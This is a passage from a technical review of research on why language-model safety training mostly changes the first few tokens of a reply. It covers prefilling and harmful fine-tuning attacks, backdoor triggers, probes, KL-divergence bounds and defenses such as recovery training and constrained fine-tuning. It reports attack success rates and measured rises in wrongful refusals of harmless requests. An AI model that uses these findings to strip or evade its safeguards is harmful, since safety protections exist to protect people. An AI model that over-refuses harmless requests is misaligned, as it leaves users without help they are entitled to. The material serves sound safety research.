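Stopping early looked like a useful defense in the poisoning experiments by Wan and colleagues because the harmful behavior appeared late in training, but here most of the damage happened early. This may be because the poisoned models had to learn a new association from a small share of their data, while Llama-2-7B-Chat only had to stop suppressing response openings it had already learned in pre-training. Stopping early is therefore a poor way to protect refusals, even if it works against some other kinds of harm.

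### Signs of harm deep in a reply

A model that continues a harmful reply may still detect that the reply is harmful. Zhang and colleagues found evidence of this using the marker that opens the assistant's turn in a chat, which comes right before many refusals in safety training. When they inserted the marker again in the middle of a harmful reply, the models often stopped and refused.

For example, Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT refused at most 1.3% of requests on any of four test sets when given 500 tokens of a harmful reply to continue. With the marker inserted again, it refused between 79% and 94%, and Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate on AdvBench returned to more than 95%. Safety training evidently had some effect on how the models handle text far into a reply, but that effect rarely appears in ordinary generation.

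The researchers also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The probe distinguished harmful from harmless conversations with more than 99.5% accuracy at the inserted marker, but worked less well on the last token the model had written. It flagged nearly all harmful replies up to 2,500 tokens long, even in a DeepSeek model that seldom refused when the marker appeared again.

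The signal also remained after fine-tuning. After 1,000 steps on harmless instructions, the probe still detected more than 99% of harmful replies in Gemma-2-9B-IT at a depth of 100 tokens. After fine-tuning on harmful data, it detected about 90% in that model and nearly all in Llama-2.

Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that models have an innate sense of safety beyond their visible refusals. The probe results support a weaker claim, because any model that predicts text well has to represent what the text is about. Pre-training alone could therefore make instructions for a bombing easy to tell apart from a recipe. The refusals after the marker are better evidence of a lasting effect of safety training, because the model acted on the information. For a developer, either result means that fine-tuning can remove refusals without removing the model's ability to recognize harm.

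### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, so the first token of the output is no longer the start of the answer. A model could therefore consider the request before deciding whether to refuse. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to do this in *SAVeR²*, using rewards for identifying harmful intent and for keeping both the thinking and the answer safe. Divergence from the model before safety training, again measured token by token, stayed high throughout the reply on harmful requests and very low on ordinary ones.

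This looks like the opposite of shallow alignment, but the response format may cause some of the divergence. Before the reinforcement learning, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the models to assess the request, explain the problem, refuse and offer an alternative, in that order. A model that follows a new template differs from its reference at every stage, whether or not its judgment has improved.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) shows that the measured location of safety training's changes can depend heavily on the reference model. It describes a model that assesses a conversation before deciding whether to answer. Compared with the base model, which starts answering at once, this model diverged sharply from the first token and stayed different throughout. Its divergence from an unaligned version, which also departed from the base model throughout, was spread over the assessment and peaked near the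 token that stated the decision. It then faded, so the text after the decision was again much the same in both models. By this comparison, safety training moved the important change later in the reply.

In models without such training, the start of the thinking can matter as much as the start of an ordinary reply. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, studied smaller models that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. These models nearly always began their thinking with a word like "Okay", even when they went on to refuse. Forcing the thinking to begin with a one-token safety prefix, such as "Safety", cut the share of harmful replies from 37.4% to 4.5% in an 8-billion-parameter model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in a 7-billion-parameter one. Longer prefixes weren't reliably better, and an eight-token sentence about putting safety first did worse than the single token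 in both models.

The result resembles Qi and colleagues' experiment with base models. This may not be a coincidence, since Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) report in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* that there is no record of these imitation-trained models receiving any safety training of their own. The models may therefore be better evidence of what models can do without safety training than of how deep that training goes.

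Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested a broader group of models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. They trained a probe to predict from a model's internal activity at the first thinking token whether it would eventually refuse. Given one request that the model refused and one that it fulfilled, the probe picked out the refused one 84% to 95% of the time. The first word was almost useless for prediction, so a test of the text alone would have missed the signal. Once the models had written a fifth of their thinking, the outcome rarely changed. For 70% to 97% of requests, depending on the model and the type of request, the usual outcome was the same with thinking on or off.

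Thinking mattered more in the experiments by Yamaguchi and colleagues. They had four reasoning models think about each request five times and sampled five answers after each round of thinking. Answers that followed the same thinking agreed much more often than answers to the same request in general, so the thinking influenced the decision. They then examined 32 requests per model for which the outcome depended heavily on the thinking. In an eight-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence of the thinking often determined whether the model refused. When the thinking began by noting that someone was asking how to commit identity theft, the model refused all 15 times. When it began by trying to figure out how someone might do it, the model almost always complied. In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI had trained to reason about its safety policies, the decision formed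 more gradually.

These results can be reconciled because Ri and colleagues averaged over thousands of requests, many of them probably clear-cut, while Yamaguchi and colleagues selected requests where the model could decide either way. Thinking probably affects a minority of decisions, and how early it does so seems to depend on the model's training.

A reasoning model can also move toward refusing during its thinking and then not refuse in its answer. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) tracked a refusal signal through the thinking of several partly aligned reasoning models. The signal stayed strong for most of the thinking, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. A reasoning model therefore has at least two vulnerable points, the start of its thinking and the start of its answer. A developer protecting refusals by limiting per-token KL divergence would have to cover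 both, and a limit on the first five tokens of the output would cover only the start of the thinking.

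## Theories of why safety training stops at the first tokens

The per-token KL measurements show where safety training changes a model, but not why the changes fade so early in the reply. One explanation is that during training, a model almost never has to stop a harmful reply it has already started. Other explanations are that the training signal is weak at later tokens, either because the model can already predict them or because they are far from the start. A developer could add the missing situations to the training data, but this might not help if the signal always weakens with distance.

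### Situations missing from training

Qi and colleagues give an informal explanation. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates replies that people wrote, and people don't write replies that start a bomb recipe and then refuse to continue. In reinforcement learning, the scorer scores only replies that the model produces. Once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening, so the scorer has almost no chance to penalize what follows one.

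The same limitation can also protect a model. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, the larger chat models rarely produced harmful behavior, so reinforcement learning had little of it to strengthen.

### Tokens the model can already predict

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers a theorem that doesn't depend on missing situations. Autoregressive consistency is a model's tendency to carry on in the direction that its text has already taken. Formally, a base model has this property on a set of replies if, for any ε above zero, there is a position t_c after which

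P_base(next token of the reply | request, reply so far) > 1 − ε

The theorem assumes that, given enough of either a refusal or a harmful reply, the base model predicts the rest with near certainty.

A model learns little from tokens it already predicts with near-certainty. It computes a raw score, or logit, for each token and converts the logits into probabilities. If the correct next token has probability p, a small increase in its logit lowers the loss at a rate of 1 − p. That rate is 0.95 for a refusal's first token if the base model gives it a 5% chance, but only 0.01 for a later token that the model expects with 99% confidence. The paper proves that if the logits respond to changes in the weights at a rate of at most C, the probabilities at late positions respond at a rate of at most C√(2ε).

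The rest of the proof follows training step by step. It covers supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model. The first gradient step comes mostly from the early tokens. It changes weights that all positions share, but the late probabilities barely respond, so the model stays nearly certain there. Its uncertainty can grow only from ε_k to

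ε_{k+1} = ε_k + C√(2ε_k) · s_k + (B/2) · s_k²

where s_k is the size of the step and B limits how quickly the response itself can change. The next step then starts from almost the same position, and the argument repeats. If the steps are small enough in total, the late probabilities finish within a chosen tolerance of the base model's. This also applies late in harmful replies, where an attacker would want the model to carry on.

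Part of the conclusion is unsurprising given the limit on total movement, because any model stays near its starting point if training moves it little enough. Greater consistency lets training go further before the guarantee fails. With a tolerance of 0.05 and the other constants fixed, an ε of 0.01 allows about four times as much movement as an ε of 0.5.

Real models look more like the second case. The researchers measured Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful reply. The average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, then leveled off near 0.5. At an ε of 0.5, √(2ε) equals 1, so the bound no longer shows that the signal weakens. The researchers argue that 0.5 is high for ordinary language, where many wordings work equally well. This supports the idea that models tend to continue a reply the way it began,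 but the gradient depends on the probability of the exact token. Late tokens could therefore still produce sizable gradients, though these may mostly teach the model a particular wording.

*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) provides independent evidence that text becomes more predictable as a model writes it. The branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens, usually fell over the course of a reply in both base and aligned Llama models. Opening a base model's reply with a few words in the style of an aligned model made the branching factor fall quickly, while inserting unexpected text could raise it again. The tasks included exam questions, news and stories, so the tendency isn't specific to refusals.

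Consistency also predicts that harmful text can redirect a reply at any point, not just at the start. The paper that presents the theorem tested this by inserting short harmful passages at random positions in refusals by Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B-IT. The attacks succeeded more than 75% of the time, but success meant only that no standard refusal phrase appeared in the next 50 tokens, so some of the continuations may have been useless. Still, the models often followed the last few words rather than the long refusal before them. This supports consistency as an explanation of how such attacks work, but it doesn't test whether consistency weakened the gradients during safety training.

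### Distance from the start of the reply

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) instead attributes the effect to token position and gives two reasons why gradients should shrink over the course of a reply. First, later tokens depend on more preceding text, which is supposed to dilute their signal. Second, early tokens influence every later prediction, so the weights that handle them receive gradients from many parts of the loss, while a late token contributes little beyond its own prediction. The paper argues that this happens in supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and DPO.

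The dilution argument is doubtful for transformers because attention lets each position draw directly on any earlier one, so the signal doesn't have to pass through the tokens in between. The paper defines a measure of gradient size at each position, but its main evidence comes from the models' outputs. It counts the tokens that are more probable under the base model than under the aligned model. In harmful contexts, the count fell from about 45 at the first positions to 35 after the fifteenth. The paper attributes the high early count to conflict between the two models' preferences and the remaining late count to insufficient training, so almost any pattern could fit the theory. The comparison also paired the Llama-3.1-8B base model with an aligned Llama-3-8B, so some of the differences may come from the version difference.

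The two theories predict different gradients for a surprising token late in a reply. The gradient should be strong if predictability is what weakens it, but weak if distance dilutes it. Qi and colleagues trained a model on replies that began with up to 100 tokens of harmful content and then switched to a refusal. Although they used the ordinary supervised loss, the model moved much further from the base model at late positions. This favors predictability over dilution. It is weaker evidence against the paper's other argument, because the refusal was the first part of each reply that counted toward the loss.

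### A reply in two parts

A small example shows how predictability and missing situations combine. Suppose a model's reply to a harmful request opens harmfully with probability a and, after a harmful opening, continues harmfully with probability b. A reply scores −1 if both parts are harmful and 0 otherwise, so the average score is −ab. Assume that separate parameters control the opening and the continuation.

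Reinforcement learning then lowers the log-odds of a harmful opening at a rate of ab(1 − a) and the log-odds of a harmful continuation at ab(1 − b). Both rates include a factor of a, so they shrink as harmful openings become rare. Once harmful openings fall to 0.1%, only ten replies in 10,000 provide any training signal about continuations, so b has almost stopped changing. The table shows b at that point for different starting values.

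| Harmful openings at the start | Harmful continuations at the start | Harmful continuations when openings reach 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 95% | 91% |
| 70% | 80% | 1% |
| 1% | 95% | 94% |
| 1% | 80% | 69% |

Training on a model's own replies can therefore also change the continuation. When a model starts at 70% and 80%, it samples many harmful replies early in training, and each one is penalized for both its opening and its continuation. The continuation changes little if it is nearly certain at the start, or if the model already refuses most of the time. Developers often do supervised fine-tuning first, which can make harmful openings rare without showing the model what to do after one. Starting values near 1% are then more realistic than values near 70%.

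### The objective or the data

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, attributes shallow alignment to the training objective, which minimizes expected harm plus a KL penalty toward the base model. Let h_t be the expected harm of a reply given its first t tokens. Young proves that the gradient of expected harm at position t is the average covariance between h_t and the score function, which is the direction in weight space that makes the chosen token more likely. The covariance is zero if every possible next token leaves the expected harm the same. Positions beyond the harm horizon, Young's term for the point where the reply's harmfulness is settled, therefore contribute nothing to this gradient.

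Young concludes that shallow safety alignment is the optimal result of standard objectives, and that more data or better optimization wouldn't change it. This holds if a harmful opening always leads to a harmful continuation (b = 1 in the two-part example). If the model sometimes recovers, the optimum is very different. Suppose a model initially opens harmfully 70% of the time and continues harmfully after 95% of those openings, with a penalty strength β of 0.1. Under the exp(r/β) rule for ideal training, it would still open harmfully about 10% of the time, but it would continue harmfully after less than 0.1% of those openings. This is because keeping the replies that recover requires less divergence from the original model than eliminating harmful openings.

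Ordinary training would reach that optimum very slowly. It first reduces harmful openings to a few in 10,000, which leaves almost none from which to learn how to continue after one. So when recovery is possible, the result is shallow because of which replies training samples, even though the objective favors a deeper one.

In supervised fine-tuning, the evidence points more clearly to the data, since Qi and colleagues changed later tokens without changing the loss. The distinction between data and objective is less clear in reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own training data. Young proposes a new penalty for failing to turn back, averaged over harmful openings from a separate source. This changes the objective but also supplies the situations missing from the training data.

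Comparing DPO with supervised fine-tuning on refusals could help separate the explanations. DPO's rejected replies are often harmful, so its training data includes what follows a harmful opening. If the lack of such data were the whole cause, DPO should change later tokens more than supervised fine-tuning does. The consistency theorem predicts a shallow result from both. However, DPO could also give a shallow result because its gradient shrinks once the model clearly favors the preferred reply, and changing the opening may be enough for that. A fair test would have to measure the later tokens before the gradient shrinks.

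Young's theory also affects how to measure the depth of safety training. Because all positions share weights, training on early tokens can accidentally shift the model's predictions at later positions. Young proves that beyond the harm horizon these shifts are unrelated to expected harm. A high KL divergence late in a reply is therefore weak evidence of deep safety training unless the model also recovers more often after a harmful opening. The paper has no experiments, but researchers could test this by measuring KL divergence and recovery rate at the same positions.

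Young expects deeper safety training to require more KL divergence from the base model and to weaken the model's abilities somewhat. The amount of divergence depends on where the trainer measures it. Raising the chance that the model turns back from a harmful reply at a given point from 1% to 60% takes about 2.1 nats at that point. If the model reaches that point in only 0.1% of its own replies, the change adds about 0.002 nats to the average divergence over those replies. A small KL budget measured on the model's own replies could therefore leave room for deep safety training if the training data includes harmful openings.

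### Predictions for larger models

Under the consistency theorem, safety training could become shallower as models grow, because larger base models predict text better and so may be more certain how a refusal or a harmful reply continues. In the two-part example, a continuation that starts at 99% instead of 95% falls only to 98.9%. But the theorem also depends on how strongly logits respond to changes in the weights, and the proof doesn't establish how that varies with model size. The paper's experiments used only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues found a falling branching factor in a 70-billion-parameter Llama, so text also becomes more predictable along a reply in at least one much larger model.

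The theory based on distance makes no clear prediction about model size. Its experiments covered models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and the paper leaves larger ones to future work. Young's theorem doesn't involve model size either. Elasticity concerns how easily later training undoes safety training, not which tokens safety training changes.

If safety training is shallow mainly because some situations are missing from it, model size matters only by changing how often the model starts a harmful response during training and how often it recovers. Faster learning alone wouldn't make the result shallower. In the two-part example, doubling the learning speed makes both probabilities fall twice as fast, but b ends at the same value. If a larger model recovered from harmful openings more often, training would have more recoveries to reinforce, so its safety training could go deeper.

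None of these papers measured whether safety training affects more or fewer tokens of a reply as models grow. A direct test would measure how confidently base models of several sizes from one family predict the later tokens of refusals and harmful replies, then give each model the same safety training. The consistency theory predicts that the most confident models will change least at those tokens.

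## Experiments that try to make safety training deeper

Safety training may be shallow because models never practice recovering from a harmful opening. Adding such openings to the training data works well against prefilling and similar attacks, but much less well against fine-tuning on harmful examples. Shallow refusals therefore seem to result from one way of training models, but there is less evidence that any other way makes refusals hard to remove by fine-tuning.

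### Teaching a model to turn back

Qi and colleagues collected 256 harmful requests x, each with a harmful reply h and a refusal r. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to produce the refusal after the first k tokens of the harmful reply, by minimizing

α · E[ −log π(r | x, h₁ … h_k) ] + (1 − α) · E[ −log π(y′ | x′) ]

where E is an average over training examples. Half the time k was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. The second term preserves the model's usual behavior by training it on harmless requests x′ and its own earlier replies y′. With α at 0.2, the training took about 160 gradient steps.

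The researchers then attacked the original and retrained models in the same ways. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Attack | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adding an optimized string to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Sampling under many settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% |
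| Fine-tuning on 100 examples of total obedience | 79.5% | 53.9% |
| Fine-tuning in a backdoor (tested with its trigger) | 90.9% | 80.0% |
| Fine-tuning on chat summaries | 23.4% | 2.1% |
| Fine-tuning on database queries | 15.4% | 3.8% |

Recovery training almost completely stopped the prefilling attack from working, although the prefills tested were no longer than the 100 tokens covered in training. It also prevented most of the accidental damage from harmless fine-tuning. But after fine-tuning on harmful examples, the model still fulfilled more than half of harmful requests.

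Some of the improvement may have come simply from more safety training, since half the examples were ordinary refusals. But Qi and colleagues had to add recovery examples to a finished model because Meta hadn't released its safety training data. Including recovery examples from the start might work better.

### Why a deeper model can still be easy to retrain

Depth describes how a model with fixed weights behaves after a harmful opening, while durability is the amount of further training it takes to change that behavior. The two-part reply from the theory of shallow training shows how a model can have one without the other.

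Suppose two models, one with shallow safety training and one with deep, each begin 0.1% of their responses harmfully. After a harmful opening, the shallow model continues harmfully 95% of the time and the deep model 1% of the time. An attacker who writes the opening therefore succeeds at those same rates.

Now suppose the attacker fine-tunes both models on complete harmful replies. If a is the probability of a harmful opening and b the probability of a harmful continuation, supervised training raises the log-odds of the opening at a rate of 1 − a and those of the continuation at a rate of 1 − b. Both rise at once because every example contains both parts, so although the deep model has more to unlearn in its later tokens, this delays the attack only slightly. When the shallow model reaches 48% compliance, the deep model is at 35% and needs only about 15% more training to reach the same level.

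The gap in the real experiment was wider, so this simple model probably leaves out something that helps. Still, making later tokens safer doesn't stop an attacker from training on those tokens.

Durability is also harder to test, because the result depends on how many training settings the attacker tries. Hossain and colleagues therefore report both a model's worst score across all their attacks and its average across malicious ones, which gives some idea of how much an attacker would need to search. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that even defenses designed for durability have proved vulnerable to simple attacks.

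### Restraining the first tokens

Qi and colleagues' other remedy leaves the safety training shallow and protects the few tokens on which it depends. Let ρ_t be the probability that the model in training gives to token t of an example reply, divided by the probability that the original aligned model gave it. The fine-tuning loss for one reply is

− Σ_t (2/β_t) · log σ( β_t · log ρ_t ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

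Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this multiplies each token's gradient by

w_t = 2 / (1 + ρ_t^β_t)

The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more probable than it was originally. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token has become ten times more probable, its weight is about 0.48 if it is the first token, 0.02 if it is one of the next four and 0.89 if it comes later. Training can therefore continue almost normally on tokens after the fifth.

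The table shows results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, including a version with the strong setting, β = 2, at every token.

| Fine-tuning data and measure | Ordinary loss | Strong restraint on early tokens | Strong restraint on all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples: attack success | 88.9% | 4.6% | 0.5% |
| Obedience examples: attack success | 79.5% | 8.1% | 3.4% |
| Backdoor, with trigger: attack success | 90.9% | 10.9% | 1.4% |
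| Chat summaries: attack success | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| Chat summaries: quality score | 51.7% | 50.1% | 42.5% |
| Math problems: accuracy | 41.7% | 37.4% | 2.1% |

Restraining the early tokens blocked most of the harm and preserved most of the useful learning. Applying the same restraint to every token was safer, but math training then left the model far below its original accuracy of 25.5%. With a weak restraint on every token, training on harmful examples still produced an 86.2% attack success rate. Limiting change equally across all tokens therefore gives a worse trade-off between safety and usefulness than concentrating the limit on the early tokens, which matter most for refusals.

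The restraint also depends on small early steps. At the start of training every weight is 1, so the first update is the same as in ordinary fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually over ten steps so that the restraint could take effect. Without this gradual increase, the attack success rate after training on harmful examples was 29.1% instead of 4.6%.

This method protects against fine-tuning only if whoever runs the training uses it. A company can impose it on customers of its fine-tuning service, but someone who has downloaded the weights can use the ordinary loss instead. Combining the method with recovery training did not consistently add protection against fine-tuning. For instance, the attack success rate after training on harmful examples was 5.2%.

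### Keeping a model aligned while it learns a task

A trainer can also restrain the model's behavior on a separate set of examples. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven methods of this general kind in *Selective Generalization* (2025). They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on bad medical advice, which can cause emergent misalignment, and tried to confine the bad behavior to medicine using about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless replies.

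Mixing these examples into the training data slightly reduced the model's general alignment. Giving them more weight helped, but the model then learned the medical task less well. The best trade-offs came from direct preference optimization and from a penalty on KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the alignment examples. The KL penalty may work better than mixing because it only penalizes changes to the model's existing predictions, while ordinary training also teaches the model the wording of the examples.

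In another experiment, the researchers trained a small Gemma model on math conversations in which users who proposed an answer were always right. The model got better at math but also started agreeing with wrong answers. Gradient projection, which removes the part of each task update that lies along the alignment gradient, worked best this time. The KL penalty also looked promising, though results varied widely over six runs.

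Alignment examples of correcting users about capital cities didn't protect the model on the kind of math problem it had trained on, but examples with such problems did. This result and Microsoft's one-prompt experiment both suggest that a KL penalty needs examples close to the behavior it is supposed to protect.

Azarbal and colleagues tested protection during fine-tuning, not resistance to altered inputs. Their methods also work only if the trainer chooses to use them, so the results don't show what would happen if someone later trained the model without them.

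### Safety reasoning and explicit decisions

Other methods train a model to consider safety before it answers. In SAVeR², Sun and colleagues rewarded not only safe thinking and safe answers but also agreement between the two and useful answers. They trained on general reasoning problems at the same time. When the safety gradient s conflicted with the reasoning gradient r, they removed the conflicting part:

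s′ = s − ( (s · r) / ‖r‖² ) · r

The method raised a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model's average safety score from 44.0% to 92.8%, while its average on math, coding and knowledge tests fell slightly, from 65.5% to 64.8%. On the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, it raised the safe reasoning score from 38.0% to 73.0%, while the general knowledge score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%.

The main drawback was more refusals of harmless requests. The seven-billion-parameter model's headline safety scores match those of a version that refused an average of 47.7% of harmless prompts on three tests, up from 4.7% before any safety training. Adding harmless examples to the training cut the refusal rate to 22.3%, but it also lowered the average score on two of the safety tests from 99.0% to 96.1%.

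*ShallowDefend* trains the model to assess the user's intent and write "comply" or "refuse" before it replies. In one version, reinforcement learning rewards only the correct label, so training needs no judge. Against attacks that spread a harmful request over several messages, this version raised the average share of safe replies from 59.9% to 90.4% for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3-8B. But wrongful refusals on one set of borderline requests rose from 30.0% to 54.4% for Llama and from 15.6% to 56.8% for Qwen.

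The researchers also overwrote the model's decision. Forcing "refuse" made even the untrained models safe, much as a refusal phrase does for a base model. Forcing "comply" made the untrained models unsafe, but the trained ones remained much safer, so training had changed more than the label. In another test, the researchers forced "refuse" and then prefilled the start of a harmful reply. A few harmful tokens undid most of the untrained models' safety. Training made the Llama model considerably more resistant but helped Qwen only slightly. The paper describes this protection as shallow by construction, since it is designed for an attacker who controls only the user's messages.

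Published tests of both methods cover altered inputs, and those of *ShallowDefend* also cover prefilled text, but none cover later fine-tuning. These models write a safety assessment first, which customers' training data usually lacks. Fine-tuning on that data would therefore produce large gradients on the first tokens, and Qi and colleagues suspect that this is how harmless data damages ordinary refusals. High KL divergence throughout a reply does not guarantee protection against this damage. A durability test should include both harmful examples and harmless data without the assessment.

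### Starting during pre-training

Safety behavior might be brittle because it is added so late in training. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) inserted short safety judgments into pre-training text, one after each passage of up to about 100 words. The text ended after an unsafe passage. They used the same format in later training, so the model learned to check its own output and stop if it became unsafe.

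They compared this with cleaning the data in an artificial world of drugs and health effects. The small models were allowed to learn that a drug causes heart failure, but they were supposed to refuse to name a drug that causes it. Removing every text that answered the forbidden question wasn't enough, because the models worked out the answer from the permitted facts. The fine-tuning in this test used harmless data.

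| Pre-training data | Prefilling success | Harmful answers after fine-tuning | Accuracy on safe questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden answers removed | 30.6% | 43.2% | 73.5% |
| All unsafe outcomes removed | near 0% | near 0% | 53.9% |
| Forbidden answers removed, safety judgments added | 7.6% | 2.2% | 75.0% |

Li and colleagues then trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on ordinary web text. Safety judgments made prefilling, optimized prompts, and fine-tuning on either harmless or harmful data less successful as attacks. This is the best evidence here that one change to training can make safety behavior both deeper and more durable. However, the models were small, and the method changed pre-training and later training together. The method also assumes that attackers use a company's fine-tuning service and can't download the weights.

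### The cost in KL and usefulness

Recovery training can deepen refusals while using little of a KL budget, because the model rarely starts its own replies with harmful text. The drop in the success rate of attacks that prefill 40 harmful tokens requires at least 0.65 nats of divergence from the original aligned model, but only on the prefilled replies. Changes to the model's other replies add to the total divergence.

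The loss in usefulness was also small. The model's win rate against an older OpenAI model on everyday instructions fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. That test barely measures usefulness on borderline requests, where SAVeR² and *ShallowDefend* lost the most.

Those two methods probably use much more KL because they change how replies begin and add a safety assessment. Both used a KL penalty, but its strength was only 0.001 for most models. Under the exp(r/β) rule, a penalty this weak would hardly limit the change, so their results don't show that such training fits within a small KL budget.

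A KL penalty can also understate the total change if the reference model is replaced during training. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) took three models that other people had modified to remove refusals and trained them with direct preference optimization. Training went in three stages, from easy examples to hard ones, using the model from each stage as the reference for the next. Compared with ordinary preference training, this extended the safety changes beyond the first few tokens and lowered attack success by an average of 16.5 percentage points across five attacks that altered the input or prefilled the reply.

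The staged method took no more gradient steps than the ordinary one, so a developer with a cap on steps could use it without needing a higher cap. But if all three stages rewarded the same behavior, ideal training could move the model as far from the original as a single stage with a third of the penalty strength. A developer who limits divergence from the original model might therefore have to stop after the first stage.

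## What theory says a small KL budget allows

Removing a model's refusals takes very little KL divergence. Suppose an aligned model refuses a harmful request 99% of the time, and fine-tuning makes it comply 99% of the time. If we count only whether each reply refuses or complies, the divergence of the new model from the old one is

0.99 · ln(0.99 / 0.01) + 0.01 · ln(0.01 / 0.99) ≈ 4.5 nats

That averages 0.015 nats per token over a 300-token reply. Whether a KL budget of about this size offers any protection depends mostly on how rare the harmful outcome was to begin with.

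### The cost of one outcome

An outcome here means any set of replies, such as all those that fulfill a particular request. If the reference model produces the outcome with probability p, the cheapest way to make it certain is to drop every other reply and scale up the remaining ones by 1/p. Every reply the new model gives is then 1/p times as likely as before, so the divergence is ln(1/p), or

−ln p

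Raising a 1% compliance rate to certain compliance requires a KL divergence of 4.6 nats, as in earlier examples. Starting from 0.01%, it requires 9.2 nats, and starting from one in a million, it requires 13.8. Safety training that makes compliance ten times rarer adds only 2.3 nats to the divergence needed to undo it.

Suppressing a rare behavior takes much less KL divergence than making one common. Eliminating an outcome of probability p requires −ln(1 − p), which is only about 0.01 nats when p is 1%. A developer with a small KL budget can therefore remove an occasional bad behavior using very little of it, but can't make a rare good behavior common.

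Raising an outcome's probability from p to r costs at least

r · ln(r / p) + (1 − r) · ln( (1 − r) / (1 − p) )

Solving for r gives the highest probability that a budget allows.

| Starting probability | With 0.02 nats | With 1 nat | With 4.6 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 3.6% | 36% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 22% | 75% |
| One in a million | 0.3% | 9.5% | 38% |

These are worst cases. Training reaches them only if it uses the whole KL budget on that one outcome, and real fine-tuning also uses some of the budget to change wording.

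A KL divergence averaged over many requests can hide a large change on a few of them. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and fine-tuning affects only the replies to those, reversing the refusals requires a divergence of 4.5 nats on each harmful request but an average of only 0.0045 nats over all requests. A developer who tracked only the overall average would see almost no change. Averages over tokens are misleading in the same way, since most of the divergence from fine-tuning on harmful examples occurs in the first few tokens.

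### Pinsker's inequality

Pinsker's inequality limits the change in every outcome at once, whatever its starting probability:

|P(A) − Q(A)| ≤ √( D(P ‖ Q) / 2 )

P(A) is the probability of outcome A under the new model, and Q(A) is its probability under the reference model. With a budget of 0.02 nats, the right side is √0.01, or 0.1, so no outcome's probability can change by more than 10 percentage points. An outcome that starts at 50% can move by almost that much.

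At or above 2 nats, the inequality rules nothing out, because its right side is at least 1 and no probability can change by more than 100 percentage points. Reversing a refusal takes 4.5 nats, well above that threshold.

The inequality would guarantee that compliance rises by at most 10 percentage points only if the developer capped KL at 0.02 nats for the whole reply, or about 0.00007 nats per token over 300 tokens. The same cap would limit useful learning just as tightly, so a model that solved half of its math problems could learn to solve at most 60% of them.

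The 10-point limit is far too loose for rare disasters. For a one-in-a-million outcome, the table's exact limit at 0.02 nats is 0.3%, but that is still almost 3,000 times the original probability.

Approximations designed for small changes can miss this. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, give a formula for how a slight change in a model affects the probability of a bad event. They find that the probability changes by roughly the covariance between two quantities: whether the event happens, and the logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities. For small changes, the KL divergence D is about half the variance of that logarithm. The largest possible change in an event of probability p is then about

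√( 2D · p(1 − p) )

At p = 50%, this approximation equals Pinsker's limit. For an event that starts at 1%, with a budget of 0.02 nats, it gives a maximum of 3.0%, close to the exact 3.6%. For a one-in-a-million event with the same budget, it gives 0.02%, about 14 times too low. The approximation is accurate only when the budget is much smaller than p.

Lee and colleagues prove that, under the same small KL budget, a developer can reduce the probability of a bad event more by first bringing out a hostile persona and then suppressing it than by only reinforcing a benevolent one. They offer this as a theoretical baseline and don't claim to have found such personas in a particular model. Because the proof relies on an approximation, the result is a better guide to fairly common misbehavior than to rare catastrophes.

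### Quantilization

A KL budget limits an average, so training can multiply the probability of a few replies by a large factor if the rest change little. In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed a stricter rule called quantilization. A quantilizer starts with a distribution of trusted actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely each is. It ranks them by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary from the institute where Taylor worked, presents this as a compromise between imitating a human and maximizing utility.

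Actions in the top fraction q become 1/q times as likely, and all the others drop to zero. No outcome can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as it was. With q = 0.01, an outcome that had a one-in-a-million chance now has at most a one-in-10,000 chance.

This quantilizer's KL divergence from the trusted distribution is −ln 0.01, or 4.6 nats. A model with an average KL budget of the same 4.6 nats could produce the one-in-a-million outcome about 38% of the time:

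0.38 · ln(0.38 / 0.000001) + 0.62 · ln(0.62 / 0.999999) ≈ 4.9 − 0.3 = 4.6 nats

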